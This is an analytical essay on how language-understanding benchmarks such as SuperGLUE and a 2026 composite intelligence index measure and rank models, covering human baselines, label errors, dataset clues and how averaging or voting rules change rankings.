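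Three of the datasets have fewer than 1,000 training examples, and only ReCoRD has more than 10,000. The inputs are more varied than GLUE's single sentences and sentence pairs. In one COPA item, the model is given the premise "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and must choose whether the cause was the sun rising or the grass being cut. In one BoolQ item, it is given a passage stating that the Coca-Cola Company bottles Barq's root beer and must answer whether the drink is a Pepsi product.

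### What BERT's low scores did and did not ensure

The selection ensured that a strong model of early 2019 scored well below people on every dataset. SuperGLUE's best baseline, BERT++, was a BERT model that, for some of the tasks, was trained on related data before fine-tuning. It averaged 71.5, compared with 89.8 for people and 47.1 for always giving the most common answer.

A low score does not show what a model lacks, though. Fine-tuning BERT on MNLI before the target task raised its score from 79.7 to 87.6 on CB and from 71.6 to 79.0 on RTE, so a shortage of inference examples explained a good part of what might have looked like poor understanding. Training details also mattered. On COPA, Wang and colleagues got 70.6% from BERT without extra training on another dataset, while Kavumba and colleagues (2019) got 76.5% from a BERT of the same size in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives,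 Clever Hans can be Clever*.

Choosing datasets with a wide measured gap between BERT and humans also favours those on which BERT happened to train badly or the sampled people happened to do well. Some of the gap would then disappear on a second measurement, even if models had not improved.

The rejection of PAWS shows another limit of the method. BERT had failed on the Quora-based PAWS pairs until its training data included similar ones. SuperGLUE provides training data for every task, so its builders looked for tasks that stay hard after training. This method would miss cases where a model fails to use an ability until it is given suitable examples, the kind of failure that PAWS and HANS revealed.

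SuperGLUE's selection process was in one respect fairer to BERT than WinoGrande's filter was to RoBERTa. SuperGLUE accepted or rejected whole datasets rather than single sentences, so items that were easy for BERT stayed in.

### Stricter rules

SuperGLUE limits competitors to six submissions a month and also restricts the data they can use. They must use the versions of the datasets distributed on its website, because other public versions sometimes divide the items differently between training and testing. They may not develop a system using the unlabelled test items or the annotated dictionary examples from which WiC's labels come.

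A system also may not share information between test examples, which rules out the ranking of candidate sentences that competitors had used on GLUE's QNLI task. Competitors must name and cite every dataset they use, including SuperGLUE's own, so that the datasets' creators get credit. They may still use ensembles, separate models for each task and any amount of pretraining.

### From 71.5 to 91.3

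Wang and colleagues expected the gaps between BERT's scores and people's to be hard to close. Within months, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) reported that Google's T5, an 11-billion-parameter model, had raised the best score from 84.6 to 88.9, less than a point below the human baseline.

Two entries passed the human baseline in January 2021. According to Endicott, in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*, a Google system called T5 + Meena scored 90.2 on 5 January, and Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 90.3 a day later. The 90.3 came from an ensemble. *DeBERTa* reports that a single model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 89.9, which is 0.1 above the human baseline.

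Microsoft called this "an important milestone toward general AI". In the same post, it said that DeBERTa was by no means at the human level of language understanding, because people can use what they learned from other tasks to do a new one with little or no demonstration. SuperGLUE hardly tests that ability, since competitors can fine-tune a model on examples of every task. The caveat considerably weakens the claim about general AI. VentureBeat ran a similarly bold headline, *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*, but the article said that SuperGLUE is neither a perfect nor a complete test of human language ability.

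Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2022) reproduce the SuperGLUE ranking of 8 October 2022 in *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution*. Their own system, Vega v2, ranked first with a score of 91.3, and the human baseline ranked eighth. For datasets with two metrics, the table gives the average of the two.

| Dataset | BERT++ | People | DeBERTa | Vega v2 |
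|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 79.0 | 89.0 | 90.3 | 90.5 |
| CB | 87.6 | 97.4 | 96.7 | 98.9 |
| COPA | 73.8 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 99.4 |
| MultiRC | 47.1 | 66.9 | 76.0 | 75.3 |
| ReCoRD | 71.7 | 91.5 | 94.3 | 94.2 |
| RTE | 79.0 | 93.6 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| WiC | 69.5 | 80.0 | 77.5 | 77.4 |
| WSC | 64.3 | 100.0 | 95.9 | 98.6 |
| Average | 71.5 | 89.8 | 90.3 | 91.3 |

DeBERTa scored below people on five of the eight datasets. Its overall lead of 0.5 points depended on MultiRC, where a 9.1-point lead added 1.1 points to its average. In 2019, T5's developers had noticed that their model beat people by a wide margin on MultiRC and ReCoRD, and suspected that the metrics for these two datasets favoured machines.

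Vega v2 had 6 billion parameters and led a Google system, ST-MoE-32B, by 0.1 points. It answered three more WSC questions correctly than ST-MoE-32B did, which alone added 0.26 points to its overall score. Zhong and colleagues also had the model label examples and then trained it on its own labels, to reduce the difference between training and test data. They do not say whether these examples included test items, which the rules forbid competitors from using in development.

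Vega v2, the winning entry, had odd diagnostic results. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) lists its score on the diagnostic set as −0.4, where 100 is perfect. The next four systems scored between 67.8 and 72.9, and people scored 76.6. On Winogender, a second diagnostic set that checks whether changing a pronoun's gender changes the answer, Vega v2 had a perfect consistency score. A system that always gives the same answer would get about 0 on the diagnostic set and 100 on Winogender. Since Vega v2 had the best RTE score among the top ten, its developers probably submitted placeholder answers for the diagnostics, which did not affect its rank. By 2022, the best of the other entries was within four points of people on the phenomena that GLUE's experts had chosen.

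The leading developers stopped submitting new entries at about this time. CodeSOTA describes the benchmark as saturated, with the highest scores between 91.2 and 91.3. Developers turned to other tests, including MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

The companies do not seem to have explained the change, but they had little reason to enter the ranking. It also favoured models designed for labelling text. Zhong and colleagues gave Vega v2 such a design because of its overwhelming advantage on the leaderboard, and the model finished ahead of Google's PaLM, a general model with 540 billion parameters. General chatbots that answered from instructions alone would have ranked far lower. Tedeschi and colleagues cite tests from early 2023 in which ChatGPT, without fine-tuning, scored 86.8 on BoolQ, 64.6 on WiC and only 58.0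 on COPA. Those figures are a poor guide to the models of 2026, but they may help explain why a company with a new general model would not have wanted to tune copies of it for eight small tasks to compete for a tenth of a point.

### How people came to score 89.8

The human baseline on SuperGLUE combines results from several groups of people working under different conditions. Wang and colleagues took the scores for four datasets from earlier papers and hired crowdworkers for the other four. The details below come mostly from Tedeschi and colleagues.

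| Dataset | Who answered | Pay per hour | Test items answered | How the score was calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Crowdworkers, five per item | $23.75 | 100 of 3,245 | Majority answer |
| CB | Crowdworkers, five per item | $23.75 | 100 of 250 | Majority answer |
| COPA | Crowdworkers, five per item | $23.75 | 100 of 500 | Majority answer |
| WSC | Crowdworkers, five per item | $23.75 | All 146 | Majority answer |
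| RTE | Crowdworkers, five per item | $17 | 500 of 3,000 | Majority answer |
| MultiRC | Four native speakers | Not given | All 166 | Majority answer |
| ReCoRD | Crowdworkers | $3.60 | All 10,000 | Not given |
| WiC | People who were not dictionary experts | Not given | 300 of 1,400 | Mean of individual scores |

SuperGLUE's own crowdworkers practised on up to 30 development items and compared each answer with the official label. They qualified for the main task if they completed at least five items and scored at or above the median. The human RTE score comes from Nangia and Bowman's earlier work on GLUE.

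Tedeschi and colleagues say the most glaring problem is that people and systems answered different sets of items. On BoolQ, people answered only 3% of the test set. A random sample of 100 items favours neither side, so the problem is less serious than it sounds, but the small sample makes the human score imprecise. With 89 correct answers out of 100, the standard error is about three points on BoolQ, or 0.4 points in the SuperGLUE average. The single DeBERTa model led people by 0.1 points in that average. When T5's developers repeatedly trained a small baseline model, its SuperGLUE average also varied, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. Nobody could tell from these figures whether a system first passed people in the first week of 2021 or some months earlier or later.

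The difference in scoring methods matters more. On most of the datasets, the human score is based on the majority answer of a panel of five, while on WiC it is the average score of individuals. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority answer is right 94% of the time. Annotators often make mistakes on the same items, so a panel would gain less than that on WiC. Even so, the WiC human score of 80.0 is probably too low to compare with the other human scores, and none of the top systems of 2022 reached it.

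Low pay may have had a similar effect on ReCoRD, where workers earned less than a sixth of what SuperGLUE's own crowdworkers received. Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that low pay explains part of the systems' lead there. This is plausible, but they did not test it by paying workers more.

### Wrong and doubtful labels

Even a careful reader loses points when the official label is wrong. Tedeschi and colleagues examined five datasets with suspiciously low human scores and listed 28 examples whose labels they consider wrong or debatable. They did not estimate how common such labels are. The test labels are private, so the examples presumably come from the training or development data.

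Some of the errors are obvious. A BoolQ passage describes shower gel as an effective and perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the label for "is it bad to wash your hair with shower gel" is "true". MultiRC labels "Mass of the object" as a correct answer to a question about motion, but "The object's mass" as incorrect. For a question about an art collector's age at death, it labels "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" as correct, but "81" as incorrect.

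Errors like these lower scores especially sharply on MultiRC because of its exact-match metric. If one label in 20 were wrong and each question had six candidate answers, about a quarter of the questions would contain an error. Someone who understood everything would still be marked wrong on those questions. This could partly explain why the human exact-match score is only 51.9, although we can't tell how much without an error rate.

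Other objections are weaker. In one CB item, a speaker says "I don't think they should abolish it", and the dataset counts "they should abolish it" as false. Tedeschi and colleagues argue that not believing something is different from believing it is false. But in ordinary English the speaker is clearly against abolishing it, and the dataset is about what speakers commit themselves to.

WiC's labels come from dictionaries, which list example sentences under each sense of a word. At a conference in Copenhagen in 2022, 25 participants judged six WiC items, and the majority disagreed with the official label on three. Seventeen people thought that "fall" had different senses in "Fall asleep" and "She fell to pieces after she lost her work", but the dataset labels the senses as the same. The votes matched the labels only about half the time, far below the 80% that annotators scored on WiC as a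 whole, so these six items must be unusually hard, but they do show that some questions have no clear answer.

A fine-tuned system has an advantage on such items if their labels follow a pattern, because it can learn the pattern from thousands of examples, while a person who has practised on 30 items mostly cannot. Nangia and Bowman's results on GLUE support this, since the human lead over BERT grew when they kept only the items on which all five workers agreed.

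In a fair comparison, people and systems would answer the same items, after experts had removed those with wrong or disputed labels. The organisers would also need to state whether the human score represents one reader, a panel or an expert, and use the same method throughout. Tedeschi and colleagues recommend training and paying annotators better, and want benchmark builders to publish every annotator's answers and describe the annotators' backgrounds, instructions and wages. They also recommend refreshing the test sets occasionally and ensuring that no document appears in both the training and test data.

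They also ask that systems explain their answers before being called superhuman. But an explanation doesn't change whether an answer is right, and they acknowledge that system-generated explanations often fail to reflect how the model reached its answer. They conclude that the evidence did not establish whether language models or people were better at these tasks.

### Clues in COPA's answer choices

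Doubtful labels can lower the human score, and accidental clues in the data can raise a system's score. COPA seemed unlikely to contain many such clues, because its authors wrote all the items themselves rather than using crowdworkers. It had also long been hard for systems. *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (2024) reports that they scored 60% to 65% in a 2012 competition.

Kavumba and colleagues hid the premise, as others had done with MNLI, and trained RoBERTa on the two answer choices alone. Its accuracy was 59.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. They then looked for words that tended to appear in only the correct or only the wrong choice. In 106 of 500 training items, only one choice contained "a", and that choice was correct 57.5% of the time. When only one choice contained "the", it was correct 38.8% of the time. These imbalances could partly be chance in such a small dataset, but RoBERTa's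 accuracy was measured on separate test items, so some of the clues must hold there too.

To see how much full models benefited, they divided the 500 test items into 190 easy ones, which the model without premises got right in all three of its training runs, and 310 hard ones. They then made a balanced training set, in which every item has a twin with the same two choices but a new premise that makes the other choice correct. *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons* (2021) gives the twin of the item about the shadow on the grass. Its premise is "The garden looked well-groomed", so the likelier cause is now that the grass was cut. Since every choice is correct once and wrong once, a model cannot learn which choices are correct from their words alone.

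| Model and training data | All test items | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original COPA | 76.5% | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| BERT, balanced COPA | 74.5% | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa, original COPA | 87.7% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| RoBERTa, balanced COPA | 89.0% | 88.9% | 89.0% |

With the original training data, BERT scored 12 points higher on items with clues than on items without them. Training on the balanced data removed nearly all of that difference but lowered BERT's overall accuracy by only two points. BERT had evidently used the clues because they were available, and could do almost as well without them. The balanced set is twice as large, which may have helped. When Kavumba and colleagues used only half of it, BERT's overall accuracy was about the same, and the gap between items with and without clues was four points.

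They conclude that RoBERTa does not appear to rely on the clues. Their figures suggest that it relied on them slightly, since its gap of 6.3 points also vanished after balanced training. But RoBERTa scored 85.3% on the hard items, far above BERT's 71.9%, so most of its higher score on COPA was a real improvement. Because all these experiments used the same test set, SuperGLUE's COPA scores can still include some benefit from clues if a developer trains on the original data.

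*Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (2022) looked for clues that also depend on the premise. RoBERTa still scored 78% with the words within each answer choice shuffled. The paper took this as evidence of superficial cues, but it is weak evidence because a reader can easily understand "rising the was sun" and connect it with a shadow.

Doing well without such clues doesn't prove that a model reasons about causes. Before BERT, a method that only measured how often words in the premise and the choices occur together in a large text collection reached 71.4% on COPA. Kavumba and colleagues accept that association is enough to solve much of the dataset.

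### Simple rules on Russian SuperGLUE

Russian SuperGLUE is a counterpart of the English benchmark with nine datasets. Its average score includes a translation of the diagnostic set, which the English average leaves out. Iazykova, Bystrova and colleagues (2021), in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Rule-Based Heuristics in Solving Russian SuperGLUE Tasks*, tried to score well on it without any language model. They looked for patterns in the training data and turned them into rules. For example, they answered "no" to any yes/no question that began with the Russian for "is it true", which was right for 89% of such questions in the validation data. Other rules only counted words. Where no rule applied, they gave the most common answer.

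The rules averaged 0.468, compared with 0.679 for the best system on the leaderboard in May 2021 and 0.811 for people. They scored higher than one small Russian language model and nearly as high as BERT. The table compares them with the best of three ways of guessing without reading the text, and with the highest model score on each dataset.

| Russian dataset | English counterpart | Guessing | Rules | Best model | People |
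|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDiRus | Diagnostic set | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| DaNetQA | BoolQ | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| RCB | CB | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| PARus | COPA | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| MuSeRC | MultiRC | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| RuCoS | ReCoRD | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| TERRa | RTE | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| RUSSE | WiC | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
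| RWSD | WSC | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

Iazykova and colleagues think the leading models probably owe a significant part of their scores to shallow patterns like these, but say they have no direct proof. The table gives only limited support for their view. Choosing the best way of guessing for each dataset already gives an average of 0.41. The rules raise that by about 0.06, and the best system raises it by 0.27. On the counterparts of COPA and ReCoRD, the rules did no better than guessing, or barely better, while models scored above 0.9. The clearest failure is on the Winograd task, where about half the models on the leaderboard had exactly the score they would get by always giving the same answer, much as happened early on with WNLI.

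These findings apply only partly to the English datasets. RWSD is a translation of SuperGLUE's WSC, and in both, always giving the same answer is right about two thirds of the time. Other datasets in the Russian benchmark, including its reading comprehension questions, were collected from scratch, so their patterns reflect how Russian annotators worked. Translation can also remove clues. Kavumba and colleagues found that "a" and "the" were among the unbalanced words in COPA, and Russian has no articles. The rules' failure on PARus therefore does not contradict the evidence of clues in English COPA, especially since Iazykova and colleagues tried only rules about length and shared words on PARus.

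The SuperGLUE paper includes a rough English equivalent, a baseline that, like SentEval's, only averages the numbers representing each word. Its average score across the tasks was 44.3, below the 47.1 for constant answers, and on BoolQ it scored 62.1 against 62.3. But on CB it scored 60.1 against 35.1, so individual words there carry considerable information about the answer. The baseline is too crude to rule out subtler patterns in the other datasets, but it suggests that simple word cues alone would not be enough for a high score on most of SuperGLUE.

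## How the choice of tasks and average decides the ranking

DeBERTa's half-point lead over people on SuperGLUE depended on one dataset, MultiRC. Without it, people would have ranked first. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) examined how much the choice of tasks affects the ranking of models against each other. They averaged the scores of 55 models over different combinations of SuperGLUE's eight tasks and ranked the models again for each combination.

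There are 70 ways to choose four tasks out of eight. Across these selections, six different models came first, and there were nearly 60 different rankings of the top three.

The second figure is less serious than it sounds, because even a swap between the third and fourth models counts as a new order. Most of the 55 models were variants of one design, the Transformer, that differed in details such as how the network normalises its numbers. Many of them probably had very similar scores, so chance differences between training runs might also have produced several winners. Six winners are harder to dismiss, although we cannot tell from the count how often each of them won.

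Dehghani and colleagues found similar disagreement in other fields. They compared rankings of 32 models on a suite of 19 image tasks. On average, the ranking on a single task agreed with the overall ranking on roughly four pairs of models in five (a Kendall's rank correlation of about 0.60). On Long Range Arena, a suite for models that process long inputs, the overall leader came first on none of the five tasks listed and was in the top three on only one. An average favours a model with no serious weakness, so someone who needs only one of the tasks may want a different model.

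The choice of tasks can also favour one type of model. Seven of GLUE's tasks involve judging how two texts are related. A Transformer that processes both texts together can compare their words directly, which is a large advantage on such tasks but often takes too much computation at scale, for instance when a search engine has to compare one question with millions of pages. Dehghani and colleagues suggest, though nobody can test it, that other, equally plausible tasks might have encouraged different designs, such as pretrained convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring words.

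### Arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means

Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, object to how GLUE and SuperGLUE average task scores. Both benchmarks use the arithmetic mean, which is the sum of the n task scores divided by n. The geometric mean is the n-th root of the product of the scores, and the harmonic mean is n divided by the sum of their reciprocals. A system that scores 90 and 50 on two tasks has an arithmetic mean of 70, a geometric mean of 67.1 and a harmonic mean of 64.3. A more even system that scores 70 and 68 gets about 69 on all three, so it ranks lower under the arithmetic mean but higher under the other two.

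Shavrina and Malykh recalculated the leaderboards of May 2021 with these means and concluded that people still held first place on both GLUE and SuperGLUE. But their SuperGLUE figures also include the two diagnostic sets, which the official score leaves out. The following table separates the two changes, using the task scores they list:

| Scores included | Mean | People | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
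| Eight scored tasks | Arithmetic | 89.8 | 90.3 |
| Eight scored tasks | Geometric | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| Eight scored tasks | Harmonic | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| Eight tasks and two diagnostic sets | Arithmetic | 89.4 | 88.3 |
| Eight tasks and two diagnostic sets | Geometric | 88.7 | 87.6 |
| Eight tasks and two diagnostic sets | Harmonic | 88.0 | 86.9 |

On the eight scored tasks, DeBERTa beats people under every mean, by 0.5 points under the arithmetic mean, 0.8 under the geometric and 1.2 under the harmonic. Its lead grows because the geometric and harmonic means penalise low scores, and the lowest score on either side is people's 66.9 on MultiRC. With the diagnostic sets included, people win under every mean. They lead DeBERTa by 9.9 points on the main diagnostic set and by about 6 on Winogender. Together, these leads outweigh DeBERTa's total lead of 4 points on the other eight tasks.

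The same thing happened lower down the table, where Shavrina and Malykh report that the system PAI Albert overtakes Nezha-Plus under the new means. On the eight scored tasks alone, Nezha-Plus is ahead on six and level on one, so it leads under all three means. It falls behind only because PAI Albert scored almost 18 points higher on each diagnostic set.

It is reasonable to argue that the score should include a test of named phenomena, but adding one would be a decision about what to count, and it would reverse the ranking even if the averaging method stayed the same.

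### An uneven comparison on GLUE

Shavrina and Malykh rank the GLUE leaderboard by geometric mean, which moves humans from 16th place to first, with 86.91 against DeBERTa's 86.25. Their table lists eight scores for each, counting MNLI's two test sets separately, and leaves out RTE and WNLI, on which crowdworkers scored 93.6 and 95.9. The geometric mean of all ten human scores is 86.91, so the human figure includes no diagnostic score.

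DeBERTa's printed geometric mean of 86.25 must include an additional score. Its official GLUE score of 90.8 implies that its RTE and WNLI results add up to about 188. Including them would give a geometric mean of about 90.5, more than four points above the printed figure. An eleventh score of about 53 would lower the mean to 86.25 and also produce the harmonic mean that Shavrina and Malykh print. DeBERTa did not score that low on any of GLUE's scored tasks, so the eleventh score is almost certainly its result on the diagnostic set.

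On the ten scores available for both people and DeBERTa, DeBERTa therefore leads by 90.5 to 86.9. If the human average also includes the diagnostic score of 80 measured with six researchers for GLUE, both have a geometric mean of about 86.25, and DeBERTa is still slightly ahead on the arithmetic mean. People are clearly ahead only when the diagnostic score is included in the systems' average but not in the human one.

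### When the kind of mean matters

The arithmetic mean of a system's accuracies on several tasks is the chance that it gets an item right when the task is picked at random and the item is then picked at random from that task. A system that is right 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another would be right 70% of the time. The geometric and harmonic means have no such plain meaning here. Shavrina and Malykh argue that the harmonic mean is the right one for rates, as it is for a car's average speed over two equal distances, but accuracy on several tasks is a different kind of quantity.

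The geometric mean has the advantage that changing a task's units doesn't change the ranking. Doubling every system's score on a task, for example, would double that task's influence on the arithmetic mean but leave the geometric ranking the same. However, the geometric mean doesn't work when a score is zero or negative, as a Matthews correlation can be. A system that gives the same answer to every CoLA item would have a geometric mean of zero however well it did on other tasks. Vega v2, with a diagnostic score of −0.4, has no meaningful geometric mean. Shavrina and Malykh acknowledge this problem.

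The three means usually rank systems the same way when the scores are similar in size or the gaps between systems are large. Shavrina and Malykh found the same order under all three on XTREME and XGLUE, two multilingual benchmarks. The choice of average matters much more for Atari games, which Dehghani and colleagues also examined. In a few games, such as Atlantis, programs score orders of magnitude higher than people, and those games dominate the mean. Researchers have therefore increasingly reported the median, which ranks the programs differently.

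### Task rankings as ballots

In *What are the best systems?*, Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) treat the ranking on each task as a ballot and combine the ballots with rules from voting theory, instead of averaging scores. They illustrate the problem with averaging using three systems, A, B and C, on six tasks where lower scores are better. The systems' total scores are 16.72, 19.61 and 20.23, so A comes first and C last. But the third task alone contributes 10, 13 and 15, while most of the others contribute less than 3. If the systems' ranks on each task are added up instead, the sums are 13, 12 and 11, and C comes first. Dividing the third task's scores by ten before adding up the scores would also put C first.

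Colombo and colleagues would ideally use the Kemeny consensus, the order of systems that disagrees least with the rankings from the individual tasks. Each time a task ranks two systems the other way round counts as one disagreement. Twenty systems can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, so the researchers approximate the consensus with the Borda count, which adds up each system's ranks across the tasks.

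In simulations with 20 systems and 20 tasks, they reversed the true order of the systems on some tasks and measured how far the final ranking went wrong. Depending on how clearly the systems differed, corrupting two, three or five tasks was enough to reverse most of the ranking based on mean scores. The best rank-based method tolerated about ten corrupted tasks. The comparison somewhat favours ranks, because the corrupted scores were further apart than the genuine ones in every setting except the one where the systems differed most clearly. On real results, including GLUE's, their method also led to different conclusions about the leading systems than the mean.

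Ranks have a weakness of their own, which a small invented example makes clear:

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 75 | 60 | 71.7 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 68 | 69.3 |
| C | 85 | 78 | 64 | 75.7 |
| D | 50 | 50 | 66 | 55.3 |

Suppose only A and B compete at first, and a system gets one point for each task it wins. A leads B by two points to one. Then C enters and wins tasks 1 and 2. A now has no points and B still has one, so B ranks above A even though neither system's task scores have changed.

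New entries change the Borda ranking less easily, but they can still change it. Before C enters, A has a rank sum of 4 and B has 5, where lower is better. After C enters, both have 7, because C ranks between them on task 3. If D, by far the weakest of the four systems, also enters, A drops to fourth on task 3. A's sum is then 8 and B's is 7, so B moves ahead. A developer could use this to push a rival down by entering a system that does well on only one task. The Kemeny consensus would keep A ahead of B here, because A beats B on two of the three tasks and the other pairwise results fit the same order.

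In voting theory, a rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives if its order of A and B depends only on how the voters rank A against B. The first-place and Borda rules lack this property. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no rule for combining rankings has it if the rule also respects unanimous preferences and does not simply copy one voter. The Kemeny consensus, for example, can violate independence when majority preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

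Arrow's result does not apply to the arithmetic mean, because the mean uses the size of each score as well as the order. Adding or removing C and D does not change the means of A and B. However, the scores have to be comparable, so that ten points of Matthews correlation on CoLA are worth as much as ten points of accuracy on RTE. Designers of a benchmark suite therefore have to choose between a ranking that depends on the units of the scores and one that depends on which other systems are included.

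### Diverse tasks and stable rankings

Neither problem would arise if the systems ranked in the same order on every task, but then a suite of eight tasks would give the same ranking as a single task. A suite with more varied tasks can show more about the systems, but its overall ranking also changes more easily when someone adds or drops a task.

Whether people or DeBERTa rank higher on SuperGLUE depends on the choice of tasks, because their strengths differ so much. By Shavrina and Malykh's figures, DeBERTa's largest lead is 9.1 points, on MultiRC, and its largest deficit is 4.1 points, on the Winograd task. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks, and DeBERTa wins 42 of them while people win 28. DeBERTa wins all 35 selections that include MultiRC but only seven of the 35 that do not.

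Suppose the eight tasks were a random sample of the language tasks that the builders might have chosen. The differences between people's scores and DeBERTa's have a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so their average has a standard error of 4.1 / √8, or about 1.4 points. DeBERTa led by 0.5 points, and SuperGLUE would have needed about 270 tasks for a lead of that size to exceed two standard errors. This is only a rough guide, because the builders did not choose the tasks at random. This uncertainty is separate from the uncertainty due to the small number of test items. Even if the scores on all eight tasks were measured perfectly, one could not predict from them who would win on eight others.

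Dehghani and colleagues mention a modest remedy for close scores, which is to group accuracies into bands one percentage point wide and give every system in a band the same rank. This would ignore many of the smallest differences, but two systems 0.1 points apart can still fall in different bands.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in 2026

Composite scores remain a common way of ranking models. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, publishes one of the best known, the Intelligence Index. It differs from GLUE in that developers do not submit answers or fine-tune a copy of their model for each task. Artificial Analysis runs the models itself, under the same conditions and with instructions but no worked examples. The index then combines nine tests into a weighted average. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 in October, six different models led at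 least one of them:

| Category | Test | What a model has to do | Weight | Best result in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produce documents for long business projects | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5, rating of 1,812 |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out office tasks across several programs | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon, 78% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% | Muse Wonder Full, 33% |
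| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change a program well enough for its maintainer to accept | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete technical tasks by typing commands | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out steps of scientific research | 15% | GPT-6 Astra, 63% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% | GPT-6 Astra, 72% |
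| General | AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions, or decline to | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 net points |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer expert questions from many subjects | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 led overall with 58 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57. Each model led by four points on one of two tests that each count for 15% of the total: Opus on FrontierCode (46% to 42%) and Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science (63% to 59%). If Artificial Analysis had left out FrontierCode and given its weight to Terminal-Bench-Science, the comparison would have moved by 0.15 × (4 + 4) = 1.2 points in Astra's favour, slightly more than the published gap. Giving a quarter of the weight to coding and a quarter to science is a judgement about what matters, and here a different split could change which model comes first.

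The stated weights also do not fully determine how much each test affects the ranking. AA-Briefcase produces a rating like those in chess, which Artificial Analysis converts to a share of the maximum with the formula

(rating − 500) / 2,000,

limited to the range from 0 to 1. A lead of 100 rating points is therefore worth 5% of the maximum on this test, or 0.75 points on the index. If the formula divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would be worth 1.5 points, although the test's official weight would still be 15%.

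Removing easy items has a similar effect. Artificial Analysis made the hard subset of CritPt by removing 30 problems that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts, which left 40. Opus scored 61% on these 40 and Astra 72%, a gap of 11 points. If both can solve the other 30, they would score about 78% and 84% on the full set, only six points apart. A tester would want the harder version because it distinguishes better between strong models, but it also gives physics more influence over their ranking.

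*AA Intelligence Index* (Raschka, 2026) lists category scores beside the totals in a gallery of model designs. Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general questions, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. A buyer who wanted help with business documents would reasonably judge the model differently from one who wanted help with research, though both would see the same 26.0 in the ranking.

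Artificial Analysis publishes some of what Ethayarajh and Jurafsky wanted from leaderboards. In October, GPT-6.1 Sol was within four points of Opus at about an eighth of the cost per task ($1.27 against $10.04). Opus scored 58 at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest, so even a single model's rank depends on how much its user is willing to spend.

### Nine versions in one year

Artificial Analysis used nine versions of its index between January and November 2026. Some revisions changed only the grading, but others changed the tests. The index had nine tests in early September. By the end of October, Artificial Analysis had dropped five of them and replaced the other four with newer versions or harder selections.

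Artificial Analysis revised its tests and their weights mainly because leading models had nearly solved some tests and developers can train on public ones. In version 4.2, it removed the science test GPQA Diamond for the first reason and doubled the weight of private test data to 40% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 5 raised that weight to 60%. When Artificial Analysis announced version 4.3, it again pointed out that a new test, AutomationBench-AA, has a private test set.

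The frequent changes keep the index difficult, but they make scores from different versions hard to compare. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists a score of 61 for that model under version 4.1.1. The model scored 57 under version 5, but this does not show that it got worse. Raschka keeps the scores from different versions in separate fields for this reason.

Even the order of two models can change. Under version 4.2, on 4 September, Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of GPT-6 Astra. In a comparison dated 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) showed the two tied. Under version 5, GPT-6 Astra was second and Claude Fable 5.1 was outside the top three. The tests had changed far more than the models, though small differences between runs may also have contributed.

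The revisions also changed the measured gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. The gap was three points under version 4.3 and twelve under version 5, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Opus scored 58. Kimi was counted as the best open model although its developer had not yet released the weights. Terminal-Bench-Science, which was new to the index, accounts for nearly four of the twelve points, and HLE-Diamond for about three. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi beat every closed model. The old tests may have hidden a real gap because they were too easy or too well known, or the new ones may happen to cover what open models do worst. The two totals don't show which explanation is right.

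### A high rank and a high rate of wrong guesses

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second overall, behind Claude Fable 5.2, and scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), it also had the second-highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience. Its hallucination rate on that test was 59%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer, instead of declining, on 59% of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

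The index accounts for this through AA-Omniscience, which contributes accuracy with a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate with a weight of 5%. A hallucination rate of 59% therefore lowers a model's index score by 0.05 × 59, or about three points, compared with a model that never guesses wrongly. To make up for this, the model would need to score about 20 percentage points higher on FrontierCode.

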